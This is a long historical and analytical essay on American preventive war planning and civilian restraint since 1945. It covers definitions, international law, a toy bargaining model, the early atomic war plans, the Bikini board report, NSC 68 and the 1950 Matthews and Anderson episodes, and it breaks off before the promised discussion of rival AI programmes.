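# Preventive war planning and civilian restraint in the United States since 1945, and what it implies for rival AI programmes

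## What is preventive war, and why would a state that is ahead want one?

A preventive war is one that a government starts because it expects its enemy to grow stronger, not because the enemy is about to attack. The idea is old, but it became more important in 1945, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb and could expect the Soviet Union to build one. Since then, American officers and officials have repeatedly planned or argued for attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger. Presidents rejected most of these proposals but carried out some. The same reasoning now appears in proposals to plan strikes on a rival state's artificial intelligence programme.

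The United States has rarely launched such attacks on a large scale. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study sponsored by the US Air Force, found one case in the sixty years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which the country used large-scale force to remove a future threat before being attacked. That case was the 1983 invasion of the Caribbean island of Grenada.

### Preventive, preemptive and first

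Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a fair example of a preventive war. In *Preventive War*, a short review of the research, Levy writes that Japan was worried because Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. Each would make Russia harder to fight in a few years.

A preventive strike has the same motive as a preventive war but a smaller aim, usually to destroy a single weapons programme or facility. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example. Barnes and Stoll (2007), in *Preemptive and Preventive War*, distinguish a strike, which destroys a limited list of targets within days, from a campaign, which is a series of operations towards one end and can extend to occupying the country. The attacker does not fully control whether a strike stays limited, since the target may hit back and turn it into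 a war.

A government makes a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. In June 1967 Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours and destroyed their air forces in a surprise attack. RAND calls this arguably the only clear case of preemption in a century. A government starts a preventive war because it would rather fight sooner than later, and it may have years to think about it.

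A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war, whatever the motive. Barnes and Stoll imagine American codebreakers reading a Soviet order to launch, and the United States launching first. That strike would be preemptive, because a Soviet attack was already under way. They also imagine American leaders attacking at once because they expect the Soviet Union to attack some day and to do far more damage if it waits a few years. A first strike based on such a forecast is preventive. A first strike can also be neither. American planners wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies invaded Western Europe, which would have escalated a war that the Soviet Union had started.

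Definitions of preventive war differ on how sure a government must be that war is coming. The Pentagon's dictionary, in the 2004 edition that RAND quotes, required a belief that the conflict is inevitable. Silverstone (2009), in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the “Preemption Doctrine”*, argues that nobody can know that the later war would happen, so a government that attacks preventively is acting on a mere possibility. RAND's view is closer to Silverstone's, and this seems the better usage, because the claim that war is inevitable usually comes from those advocating the attack and is itself in dispute. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, adds "precautionary" war, for attacks on a state that might one day become a threat although nobody strongly believes that it is becoming one. In practice, precautionary war will be hard to distinguish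 from preventive war.

Levy also worries about the label because wars have several causes. He can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth, but they also had an ally to support and, once the crisis had begun, strongly believed that whoever mobilised and attacked quickly would win. Levy therefore uses "preventive war" only for a strategy, or for a war in which the preventive motive was the main cause.

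American officials have blurred these distinctions, especially since 2002. In that year's National Security Strategy, the public document in which a president sets out foreign and defence policy, the George W. Bush administration promised to act "preemptively" against terrorists and against hostile states seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But it reserved the right to do so "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Nobody can call an attack imminent without knowing when or where it will come. Silverstone and Gray both conclude that the administration used the word "preemption" to mean prevention.

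Part of the reason must be that the accurate word, "prevention", carries a stigma. Preemption has a respectable place in law that prevention mostly lacks, so calling an attack preemptive helps justify it. Gray suspects that some of the misuse was deliberate. Officials certainly knew the difference. In a January 2003 speech, Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, explained the lawyers' distinction and argued that it had begun to break down because secretive governments and catastrophic weapons made it hard to tell when an attack was imminent.

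Some cases are also hard to classify. A danger can be years away and still be stoppable only this month, which is how Israeli leaders saw Osirak. RAND therefore grouped preventive and pre-emptive attacks under one heading, "anticipatory attack", and separated them where the difference mattered. The loose use of "pre-emptive" has since spread to writing about AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive" war in the period before one state builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though its argument is mostly about preventive war.

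### Imminent and distant threats in law

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council may authorise an exception, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes it. The Soviet Union was one of the five, so no American president could have expected the Council to authorise force against it. The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether those words rule out acting before an attack. According to RAND, most accept some right to anticipate one, on terms that date back to 1837.

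In December 1837 British forces crossed to the American side of the Niagara river and boarded the *Caroline*, a steamer that Canadian rebels were using. They set it on fire and sent it over the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later argued that such an act requires a necessity of self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Lawyers have since reduced his argument to two tests, necessity and proportionality. On the strict reading of necessity, a state may strike first only when an armed attack is imminent and certain, or nearly certain. A threat that is years away fails this test, and most legal scholars hold that the size of the feared harm does not change the rule.

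The strict reading may permit self-defence against weapons that arrive without warning only when it is too late to be of use. RAND gives the example of 11 September 2001, when nobody knew that the attacks were imminent until they were over. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar whose proposal RAND examines, would loosen the requirement on timing but keep the demand for evidence. A state could act in the last window in which it can still foil an attack, provided that the attack is almost certain to come.

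Gray goes much further, calling preventive action "legal, or legal enough". He follows Elihu Root, an American lawyer who held in 1914 that a state may act early enough to protect itself. Gray admits that on this reading the law places no real constraint on a decision to use force.

None of the looser standards had won wide acceptance when RAND surveyed them in 2006. RAND expected the law to matter mainly through its political effects, because governments that think an attack is illegal are less likely to lend bases, open their airspace or help afterwards.

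### Who drafts, who advises and who orders

In the United States, civilians decide whether to use force, and officers do most of the preparation. The president is commander-in-chief and gives the order. The secretary of defense, a civilian appointed by the president, runs the armed forces on the president's behalf. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services, advise both. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), an air force command that existed from 1946 to 1992, operated the nuclear bombers and later the land-based missiles, and did much of the detailed planning for nuclear war. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's committee for foreign and military policy, which it sets out in numbered papers. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war and approves the funding, though presidents have often used force without a declaration.

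Military staffs write both war plans and options, which readers of the archives easily confuse. A war plan describes how forces would fight if a given war began, and staffs write such plans for many wars that nobody intends to start. An option is a course of action staffs prepare for a president to accept or refuse. A plan for bombing Soviet cities is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone proposed to begin the bombing.

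A president can refuse to attack even when his senior advisers urge it. During the Taiwan Strait crisis in early 1955, President Eisenhower's senior military advisers and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, repeatedly asked him to attack military facilities in southern China. According to Silverstone, he refused, telling Dulles that the country sometimes had to accept a military disadvantage rather than be the side that started the war. Dulles was a civilian, so the disagreement was not simply between military and civilian leaders.

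### The commitment problem

A state that is ahead could use its strength to bargain instead of risking war, so a decision to attack needs explaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war is destructive, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lays out the algebra, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that two states each have an even chance of winning a territory worth 1, and that fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. Each expects 0.4 from war. One of them can offer the other 0.4 and keep 0.6, and the extra 0.2 is the value that war would have destroyed. A rational explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from finding such a bargain, or from keeping it.

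One reason states go to war is that they keep secrets about their own strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew its untested army better than the Russians did, but, as Fearon points out, it could not usefully share what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

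Secrets do not explain every war, though. Powell observes that by 1939 Britain was readier to fight Hitler because it had learned more about him. The commitment problem explains preventive war. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and no court or police force stands above states to enforce a bargain, so one made today may not hold. Powell shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts of power.

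A toy model, much simpler than either author's, shows how this works. Something in dispute yields a benefit of 1 each year for ever. Both sides value a benefit next year at a fraction *d* of the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10 when *d* = 0.9. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p* = 0.9, but a war next year with probability only *q* = 0.4. The winner takes the whole stream, and the declining state loses *c* from fighting, whichever year the war happens.

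War now is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to the declining state. Peace is worth at most:

1 + *d* × max(0, *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

The 1 is this year's payment, and the rising state might concede all of it to avoid a war. From next year, the rising state has to offer only what its rival could then get by fighting, or nothing if fighting would leave that rival worse off than surrender.

If *c* is 2, war is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 2.8, so it attacks.

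Yet both states would prefer a deal to war. If war also costs the rising state 2, it expects 1 − 2 = −1 from fighting today. Suppose the declining state kept three quarters of the payment every year. It would get 7.5 and its rival 2.5, so both would do better than by fighting. But by next year the rising state could expect 6 − 2 = 4 from war. It would threaten to fight unless it got new terms, and the declining state would have to settle for as little as 0.2 a year. Both states can foresee this, so the declining state cannot rely on a promise of three quarters today, even if the rising state's leaders make it sincerely.

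In this model, the leading state has a motive to attack only because it expects to lose its lead. If *q* stayed at 0.9, peace would be worth up to 7.3 and that motive would vanish.

The answer also depends on what the war would cost:

| Cost of war (*c*) | War now | Peace, at most | Better for the declining state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.8 | War |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | No difference |
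| 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace, if it gets more than half of this year's payment |

Expected retaliation is the most obvious thing that could raise the cost that high. Suppose that the fighting itself costs 2 and that nuclear retaliation would cost 30, three times the value of everything in dispute. A one-in-five chance of retaliation adds 6 and brings *c* to 8. Any greater chance makes peace the better choice. So a rival can reverse the decision even with a small arsenal, if there is a fair chance that some of its weapons would survive and get through. The temptation to attack is therefore greatest just before the rival can retaliate at all, when its programme is youngest and the evidence about it is thinnest.

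The last row of the table also shows where the model is too pessimistic. In the model, the declining state gets nothing after the first year, because by then it cannot gain by fighting. In reality, a state that could still do terrible damage would have bargaining power, and a stronger rival would often leave it alone rather than risk its own cities. The model omits this kind of deterrence, so it understates the value of peace, most of all between nuclear powers.

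### Doubt about the threat and about the attack

The model assumes that the rising state will certainly exploit its strength. RAND treats this as uncertain and builds its framework around two variables. The first is how certain it is that the enemy will attack unless it is attacked first. The second is the advantage of striking first, meaning how much better off the attacker would be than if it waited and the enemy attacked at a time of its own choosing. This advantage includes political and moral effects as well as military results. In October 1973, for example, Israel considered hitting Egypt before Egypt attacked, but held back because striking first would have hurt it diplomatically.

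Whether to strike first depends on the sizes of the possible gain and loss as well as the odds that the enemy means to attack. RAND correctly remarks that at even odds, striking first is as likely to make matters worse as better, and concedes in a footnote that the sizes matter too. In the toy model with a war cost of 2, war is worth 7 to the declining state, and peace with a dangerous rival is worth 2.8. If a harmless rival would leave the state the whole stream, worth 10, then attacking a harmless rival loses 3, while attacking a dangerous one gains 4.2. Attacking is therefore better on average if the chance that the rival is dangerous is above 3/7.2, or about 42 per cent.

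When an attack depends on several uncertain claims, their probabilities multiply, and the product can quickly fall below such a threshold. In an example from Barnes and Stoll, there is a 60 per cent chance that a state is building a weapon of mass destruction, and a 30 per cent chance that it would use the finished weapon against the United States or its interests. The chance of both is 18 per cent, which in the model makes peace worth about 8.7 and war 7. An advocate of attack could reasonably reply that a weapon can be useful without being fired. Levy counts the concessions that a stronger rival could extract by threats as well as the wars it might start. The percentage should cover both, but the chance of blackmail is no easier to estimate.

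Better intelligence can remove only part of this doubt. RAND distinguishes not knowing what a rival has decided from the uncertainty that remains when the rival has not yet decided. Spies cannot report a decision that has not been made, and this second kind of uncertainty is a major factor in preventive cases. Leaders fall back on general beliefs about rising powers or certain kinds of regime, and these can be badly wrong. The German leaders who feared Russia in 1914, for example, overestimated how fast its economy was developing.

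The attack might also fail, and the more war costs, the higher the declining state's chance of winning must be for fighting to be the better choice. If the threat is certain, that chance must be above 48 per cent when war costs 2 and above 70 per cent when it costs 6.

For a limited strike, the harder question is how long success would last. Barnes and Stoll note that the attacker may not know where all the facilities are, that some may be too well protected to destroy, and that the target can rebuild the rest. Even a completely successful strike may only delay the programme. Levy likewise treats the time needed to rebuild as one of the main variables, and doubts that a few years' delay is always worth the risk. In the toy model, a strike that costs 2 and is sure to work must delay the shift in power by four years to break even. If the strike has only an even chance of working, and failure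 leaves matters as they were, a successful one must delay the shift by eight years.

Levy's review adds several factors that such arithmetic leaves out. Leaders have more reason to attack when they expect the shift to be large and permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's advantage would be temporary, which Levy considers the critical reason they chose appeasement. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves less time for ordinary responses such as rearming or finding allies. Limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they take the rival across a threshold, the clearest being its first nuclear weapon.

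A president may also give the future less weight, because the political damage from a preventive war comes during the president's own term, while the harm from waiting may fall on a successor. In the model this amounts to a lower *d*. At *d* = 0.5 the whole stream is worth only 2, so a war that does 2 worth of damage at once is worth less than nothing, while peace is worth up to 1. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, thought it very out of character for politicians to stake everything now on a speculative gain far in the future. Levy is less sure. Psychologists have found that people who face losses tend to take bigger risks, and leaders who watch their country's lead disappear are facing a loss. How these pressures balance often depends on the leader's outlook and appetite for risk, which Levy admits is hard to measure even in a single historical case.

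## What did American planners draft while only the United States had the bomb?

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had the kind of shrinking advantage that makes preventive war tempting. During those years, its military staffs wrote plans for a war with the Soviet Union. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) argues that the idea of preventive war influenced their work. The documents support him only partly, because most of the war plans begin with a Soviet attack. The arguments for an American attack appear instead in lectures, letters and one official report that went to the president.

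### How the staffs built a plan

The planners first had to guess how a war would start. In the first joint plan, in 1946, they assumed that the Soviet Union had attacked an American ally on its borders. In the next, Pincher, they assumed a Soviet invasion of the Middle East and its oil fields, with an attack on Western Europe at almost the same time. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Early War Plans* (2012) reports that they counted 197 Soviet and satellite divisions against 17 Western ones, and expected the Red Army to overrun most of continental Europe. However, analysts in the early postwar studies that Gentile cites expected Moscow to avoid a major conflict for several years, and thought that if war came, it would be because Moscow had misjudged the risks.

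The planners then chose targets. In October 1945 the JCS had approved a report that gave the atomic bomb two uses, wrecking industry and terrorising a population into surrender. Planners mostly preferred to attack industry, and for Pincher they listed transport, oil, tanks and ball bearings, much the same targets that American bombers had attacked in Germany and Japan. The airmen's own part of Pincher concentrated on oil, because seventeen cities accounted for 67 per cent of Soviet production, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a student essay that draws on the published histories.

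By 1947 the airmen had listed more than 5,000 possible targets, 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union. But the United States had no agents inside the country before 1949. It relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet Union, and much of the information in bomber crews' target folders was out of date or wrong.

An atomic bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds. The B-29 bomber would have had to carry it but could not reach its targets from American soil, so planners needed airfields much closer to the Soviet Union. For the war plan Pincher, they chose Britain, Egypt and India, and assigned the navy to secure the sea routes. Frank Everest, an air force general, admitted there would not be enough aircraft in the near future for all the bases marked on the charts.

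The planners also had to say how many bombs they needed without knowing how many existed. In the first joint plan they wanted 196 bombs for twenty Soviet cities, when the American stockpile was nine.

A finished plan went to the JCS, then to the civilian secretary and the president. The JCS did not have to approve or reject a plan outright. They never approved Pincher, for example, but let the staffs keep using it for planning.

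### From Broiler to the Harmon report

Broiler, a 1947 plan, was more specific than Pincher. The planners assigned 34 atomic bombs to 24 cities, including seven bombs to Moscow, and assumed that the air force could repeat the attack if the first did not stop Soviet war industry. Many air force leaders worried about the morality of using atomic bombs on cities. Carl Spaatz, who then led the air force, answered that the aim was to destroy the source of the enemy's strength, not the cities. But much of Soviet industry was in the cities, so the distinction would have meant little to the people living there.

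Gentile writes that the JCS approved Broiler in November 1947, but the Air & Space Forces Association calls a later plan, Halfmoon, the first that the JCS approved after the war. Gentile and the Association may mean different things by approval, since the JCS could accept a plan as a working basis without formally approving it.

Most of the targets in Crankshaft, a 1948 plan, were familiar: refineries, submarine docks, aircraft factories, foundries and power plants. But the planners also wrote that it might become advisable to give up on destroying the enemy's means of fighting and attack the will of the Soviet people instead. They stopped short of making this change and asked for a better understanding of how killing civilians would affect a country's will.

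Halfmoon, also from 1948, covered the first year of a war beginning with a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The planners expected Western troops to retreat to the Rhine and then leave through French and Italian ports. American bombers would begin an atomic offensive from Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa about fifteen days after the Soviet attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the plan but complained that it stopped after a year. Early in 1949 the staffs expanded it into Trojan, which assigned 133 bombs to 70 industrial centres, including eight bombs for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The first 25 bombs would fall on the ninth day of the war.

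In May 1949 the JCS received the Harmon report, which partly answered the question Crankshaft's planners had left open. An ad hoc committee had estimated the effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities, the same number as in Trojan. It expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but not to break public morale. The bombing might instead confirm Soviet propaganda, unite the people and "increase their will to fight". The committee saw speed as the main benefit, because nothing else could seriously damage the Soviet war effort so quickly. Gentile takes this as support for striking "first and hard", but the words he quotes concern how quickly the bombing would work, not who should start the war.

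### Few bombs, few bombers and civilian custody

For several years the plans were well ahead of the means to carry them out. The figures for 1946 and Trojan come from the Air & Space Forces Association and the rest from Battle:

| Year | What planners wanted or expected | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 196 bombs for 20 cities | 9 bombs |
| 1947 | 34 bombs for 24 cities (Broiler) | 22 B-29s able to carry atomic bombs |
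| 1948 | At least 100 bombs in stock | About 50 bombs in June |
| 1949 | 133 bombs for 70 industrial centres (Trojan) | The first B-36s able to carry atomic bombs |

Losses, distance and understaffing could have limited what the 22 bombers achieved. In 1946 planners had allowed for losses of up to 35 per cent. If losses at that rate came on the way in, 22 aircraft would deliver about 14 bombs on their first raid. Air force leaders quietly accepted that some of Broiler's targets were so distant that crews would have to fly one-way missions, so even a bomber that reached its target might not be able to fly again. SAC as a whole had only half its full manpower in 1947. Curtis LeMay, who took over the command in October 1948 and replaced its senior officers, needed several years to make it effective.

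The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the wartime bomb project from the army, held the atomic bombs and controlled their assembly, so Strategic Air Command had none of its own. The commission was so secretive that the people planning the bombing knew little about the weapons until the end of 1947. Until September 1948, they could not be sure that President Truman would authorise the use of atomic bombs in a crisis.

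Truman was not spending as if he expected to start a war. In mid-1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion, almost twice his limit. He resisted raising it, partly because he feared visible rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war.

### How the Bikini report reached the president

An official proposal to attack before being attacked came out of the tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, where the army and navy exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships in July 1946. The JCS appointed a board to evaluate the tests, with particular attention to their strategic implications. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, which had three civilian members and four officers. It held its last meeting on 24 June 1947 and dated its final report that month.

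December 1947, which Gentile gives as the report's release date, is the date of a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper about publishing it, *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947), which reproduces most of the text. The White House had a copy by 30 July, when Parsons (1947) informed the Atomic Energy Commission in a memorandum, *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board*, that the president's naval aide had received one. Whether Truman read it then is unclear.

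The board started from the premise that the United States had no defence against atomic attack. Shelters and dispersal might protect a small military site but not a city, and fighters and radar could not cover so large a country. A surprise attack with enough atomic bombs might therefore defeat even a much stronger nation. The board argued that, by tradition, a president could use force before Congress declared war only after the country had lost lives or property, and with atomic weapons that would be too late. It wanted Congress to redefine aggression to include "the readying of atomic weapons against us". The president would then have a legal duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation", in this case a first strike, whenever this was needed "to prevent or frustrate an atomic weapon attack upon us".

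The board insisted that the power to make war belonged to Congress, which could never delegate it. It therefore proposed standing orders, under which Congress would define in advance what counted as an incipient attack, revise the definition periodically, and decide whether to publish it or keep it secret. The president would have less discretion than before, because he would have to attack once he found that the definition had been met.

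Most of this is an argument for preemptive attack, because the trigger is an enemy preparing to strike. But in one paragraph the board wrote that a country stockpiling fissionable material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb, might not be committing aggression, while the discovery that another country was doing the same at another time might "call for swift action in the national defense". A country that is only accumulating material is not about to attack, so action against it would be preventive. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) rightly identifies this passage as an opening for preventive war.

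The board wanted the public to read these proposals, so it prepared an edited version of the report and a draft press release that gave the most prominence to the new definition of aggression. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission asked for cuts on security grounds, as Trapnell (1947) told the commissioners on 5 August in *Final Report J.C.S. Evaluation Board for Operation Crossroads*. The JCS made further cuts, bracketed the passages on striking first, and sent the result to Compton in November.

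In their paper of 29 December, the JCS described the bracketed passages as "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview". They asked the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, to point the passages out to Truman before Truman decided on publication. Compton had already worked out what to do if Truman cut them. One sentence said that if an enemy "prepares an attack", the United States should overwhelm him before he could do significant damage. Compton suggested changing "prepares an attack" to "attacks", which would turn a call for preemptive attack into an ordinary statement about fighting back, and the JCS agreed.

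The JCS asked the president to consider the passages before releasing a report to the public. They had wording ready for either keeping or removing the passages and recommended neither, so the National Security Archive overstates their position when it describes them as wanting the passages removed. Gentile overstates it in the other direction when he writes that they agreed the president should consider reorienting strategy to allow an offensive strike on the Soviet Union, which the text they sent him does not name. His observation that they made no attempt to argue against the proposal is better supported.

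In a covering letter, which Gentile summarises, Forrestal told Truman that the bracketed passages concerned legislation to redefine aggression and to make atomic retaliation a presidential duty. Gentile thinks Forrestal wrote "retaliation" to hedge about preventive war. A simpler explanation is that he was repeating the word from the board's recommendation. The letter is therefore very little evidence of what Forrestal himself wanted.

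Compton wrote that part of the board's purpose would be achieved once the president had seen the passages. Strong objections from senior officials in the State and Defense Departments prevented publication, and the report stayed secret until 1975.

### Were these plans for preventive war?

Gentile defines preventive war as striking an enemy when it appears to threaten the country with an air attack. This definition also covers preemptive attacks, so evidence for one can look like evidence for the other. He also argues that planners in these years thought about winning a war, not deterring one. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, an official air force history, disagrees and describes the atomic striking force as a deterrent. Trojan's planners did write that if Moscow doubted American willingness to use the bomb, it might start the war they were trying to avert. Even if Gentile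 is right about deterrence, it does not follow that the planners had preventive war in mind.

What matters is the event that sets off the American attack:

| Document | What sets off the American attack | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pincher, Halfmoon, Trojan | A Soviet invasion | Plan for a war the Soviet Union starts |
| JCS memorandum on mobilisation, February 1947 | Recognition that war is "practically at hand" | Preemptive at most |
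| Bikini report, June 1947 | Preparations for an atomic attack; in one paragraph, a stock of fissionable material | Mostly preemptive, partly preventive |
| LeMay's remarks to air force commanders | Signs that an attack is coming | Preemptive |
| US Strategic Bombing Survey, volume on the Pacific air war, 1947 | An enemy building forces for America's eventual destruction | Preventive |
| General Kenney's letter to the air force chief of staff | The belief that the country is already at war | Preventive |

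Broiler and Crankshaft probably belong in the first row. Gentile quotes no passage from either plan in which the United States starts the war, though such a passage would have been his best evidence. The Harmon report fits none of the three kinds because the committee was estimating results, not proposing a war.

The February 1947 memorandum is more ambiguous. In it, the JCS wrote that early American entry into a war would bring important military advantages. "Entry" suggests joining a war that others have begun, as the United States did in late 1941, but the phrase could also cover attacking before the Soviet Union did.

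Another uncertain case is an April 1948 memorandum by Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the Bikini board. According to Gentile, Ofstie hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if the Soviet Union seemed to be planning one, which would be preemptive. Gentile says Ofstie also strongly advocated an atomic preventive war but does not quote that passage, and with so broad a definition it is hard to know what Ofstie was asking for.

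Some officers wanted to act early. General Orvil Anderson argued in the Bombing Survey volume, as its main author, that destroying a hostile force before its owner could use it was defence and not aggression. He and the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly argued for preventive war in 1950. Bernard Brodie, the nuclear strategist, later wrote that before 1950 the idea had been a live issue for a "very small but earnest minority".

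George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor at SAC, worried about how long the air force would need to launch its first atomic strike after war began. He saw the delay as another reason to reconsider preventive war, though he rejected the term. "It would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war," he wrote. His military reasoning was stronger than his objection to the term. If SAC needed nine days to start bombing, as in Trojan, it could preempt only an attack that it saw coming more than a week ahead, and American intelligence on the Soviet Union was far too poor for that. The Bikini board had acknowledged this weakness when it asked for a much better intelligence service than the country had ever had. In a preventive war, the attacker could choose the date and prepare in secret.

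A president who chose to attack first could also have used the plans, because the target folders and bombers would have been the same. But by the planners' own forecasts, attacking first would have been a bad choice. The cost of war, *c* in the toy model, was high even before the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs. The Red Army would probably have overrun most of Western Europe whoever started the war. If the Harmon committee was right, 60 to 70 per cent of Soviet industry would have survived the bombing, and the Soviet people would have gone on fighting. The United States would also have needed British airfields, so the British government would have had to agree to a war that Washington started.

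## Why did Truman and Eisenhower reject preventive war?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both understood that the American lead would shrink as the Soviet Union made more bombs, and both refused to start a war to prevent this. The likely course of such a war changed between their presidencies. In 1950 American bombers could have hurt the Soviet Union badly but could not have stopped its army from overrunning Western Europe. By 1954 they could have done far more damage, but the Soviet Union could have devastated America's allies and seriously damaged the United States in return.

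### The objections in NSC 68

In April 1950 Truman received *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, and a small team. An advocate of preventive war could have agreed with its assessment of the military balance. Nitze's team expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to make a very heavy surprise atomic attack, and that the United States would need much larger forces to deter it or be reasonably sure of surviving it. They thought American atomic superiority was holding the Soviet Union back for the time being, but that the position might become disastrous in 1954 if nothing changed.

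Nitze's team compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rearming quickly. Supporters of war said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and was holding back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that the democracies would probably never mobilise properly until a war forced them to. Nitze's team called this last argument "a powerful argument in the light of history", but thought the considerations against war were so compelling that the West had to prove the argument wrong.

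The military objection was that a preventive attack would not win the war. The United States could take the offensive only with atomic weapons, and Nitze's team did not expect those alone to make the Soviet government surrender. The Harmon committee had reached much the same view of the bombing a year earlier. Nitze's team thought the Red Army would still be able to dominate most or all of Europe and Asia, and that a long war would follow, destroying Western Europe's free institutions and crippling its ability to recover.

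NSC 68 objected to preventive war on moral grounds, though it expected the public to support the war once it had begun. It argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and would doubt that their government had honestly tried for a settlement, and that responsibility for starting the war would be "morally corrosive".

The political objection concerned what would follow a victory. Even more people abroad would have these doubts, especially in Western Europe, where a Soviet occupation would by then have killed the most outspoken anti-communists. The United States would have to build a stable international order among people who blamed it for the war. Nitze's team concluded that winning the war would bring the country little closer, if at all, to winning the conflict of ideas. In the toy model, the winner of a war gets everything in dispute, but Nitze's team doubted that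 the United States would.

Nitze's team admitted in NSC 68 that the moral and political objections to preventive war were impossible to measure, but thought them strong enough to rule out an attack. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the team wanted rearmament and had reason to make the alternatives look bad. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government into responding, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*. The team also used preventive war as an argument against isolation, warning that Americans who had withdrawn from the world might one day favour a surprise attack out of desperation. The military objection is the most convincing of the three, because it matched the estimates of people who were not promoting a programme.

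Rearmament was also a direct answer to the argument for preventive war, because a state that keeps its lead loses the motive to attack. Nitze's team hoped to push the danger date "into the future" to give the Soviet system time to change. In the toy model, the declining state starts with a 90 per cent chance of victory. If the cost of war is 2, it still prefers to attack unless it can keep that chance at about 87 per cent or higher. No programme could have held the balance that steady while the Soviet Union was building its first atomic arsenal. The United States also had to rely on deterrence, which the toy model omits.

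### Matthews and Anderson speak in public

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, before Truman had agreed to pay for the rearmament. American troops were soon fighting there, and preventive war became a public controversy.

On 25 August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech at the 150th anniversary of the Boston Navy Yard that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The American revolutionaries, he said, had been "aggressors for freedom" when they started a war with their mother country. He said Americans should now declare that they would pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation". *What Are We Waiting For*, a short history of the episode, gives the main lines of the speech.

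The administration disowned the speech at once. *Aggressors for Peace* (Hearne, 1950), a confidential report from the Irish embassy in Washington three days later, explained that the government had to do so because the speech, taken literally, clearly treated war as an instrument of policy. The Soviet Union would use it to show that Americans in the highest positions wanted war. Philip Jessup, a senior American diplomat, said in a broadcast that dropping atomic bombs on Moscow was "not the American way of doing things". On 1 September, Truman said in a broadcast that the country did not believe in preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

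Hearne suggested a milder reading of the speech. Matthews may have meant only that if the Soviet Union set off several wars at once and scattered American forces dangerously among them, the United States might declare war on it, which would not be preventive. But "instituting a war" is an odd way to describe that, and Hearne, who had recently had Matthews to dinner, was inclined to be kind to him. More usefully, Hearne wrote that many people in the Pentagon believed the Soviet Union had been waging war on the West since as early as 1944, so they would have regarded an attack on it as defensive.

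TIME's *Off to Ireland* reports that the speech made Truman angry, but Matthews kept his job until 1951, when Truman nominated him as ambassador to Ireland. This was hardly a punishment, since Matthews had told Hearne at that dinner, some weeks before the speech, that the embassy in Dublin was his great ambition. An admiral had also already asked Truman to give Matthews a diplomatic post for the good of the navy. Truman had been much harsher with Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, whom he dismissed in 1946 after a speech urging a softer line towards Moscow.

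General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College in Alabama, did lose his job. He had run the college since 1947 and, according to TIME's *The Five Nests*, lectured its officers for three or four hours at a time on why the United States should launch an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. Shortly after Matthews's speech, a reporter from the *Montgomery Advertiser* asked him to say it on the record, and he did. "I don't advocate preventive war, I advocate the shedding of illusions," he said. He said that the country was already at war, that given the order he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests" in a week, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation.

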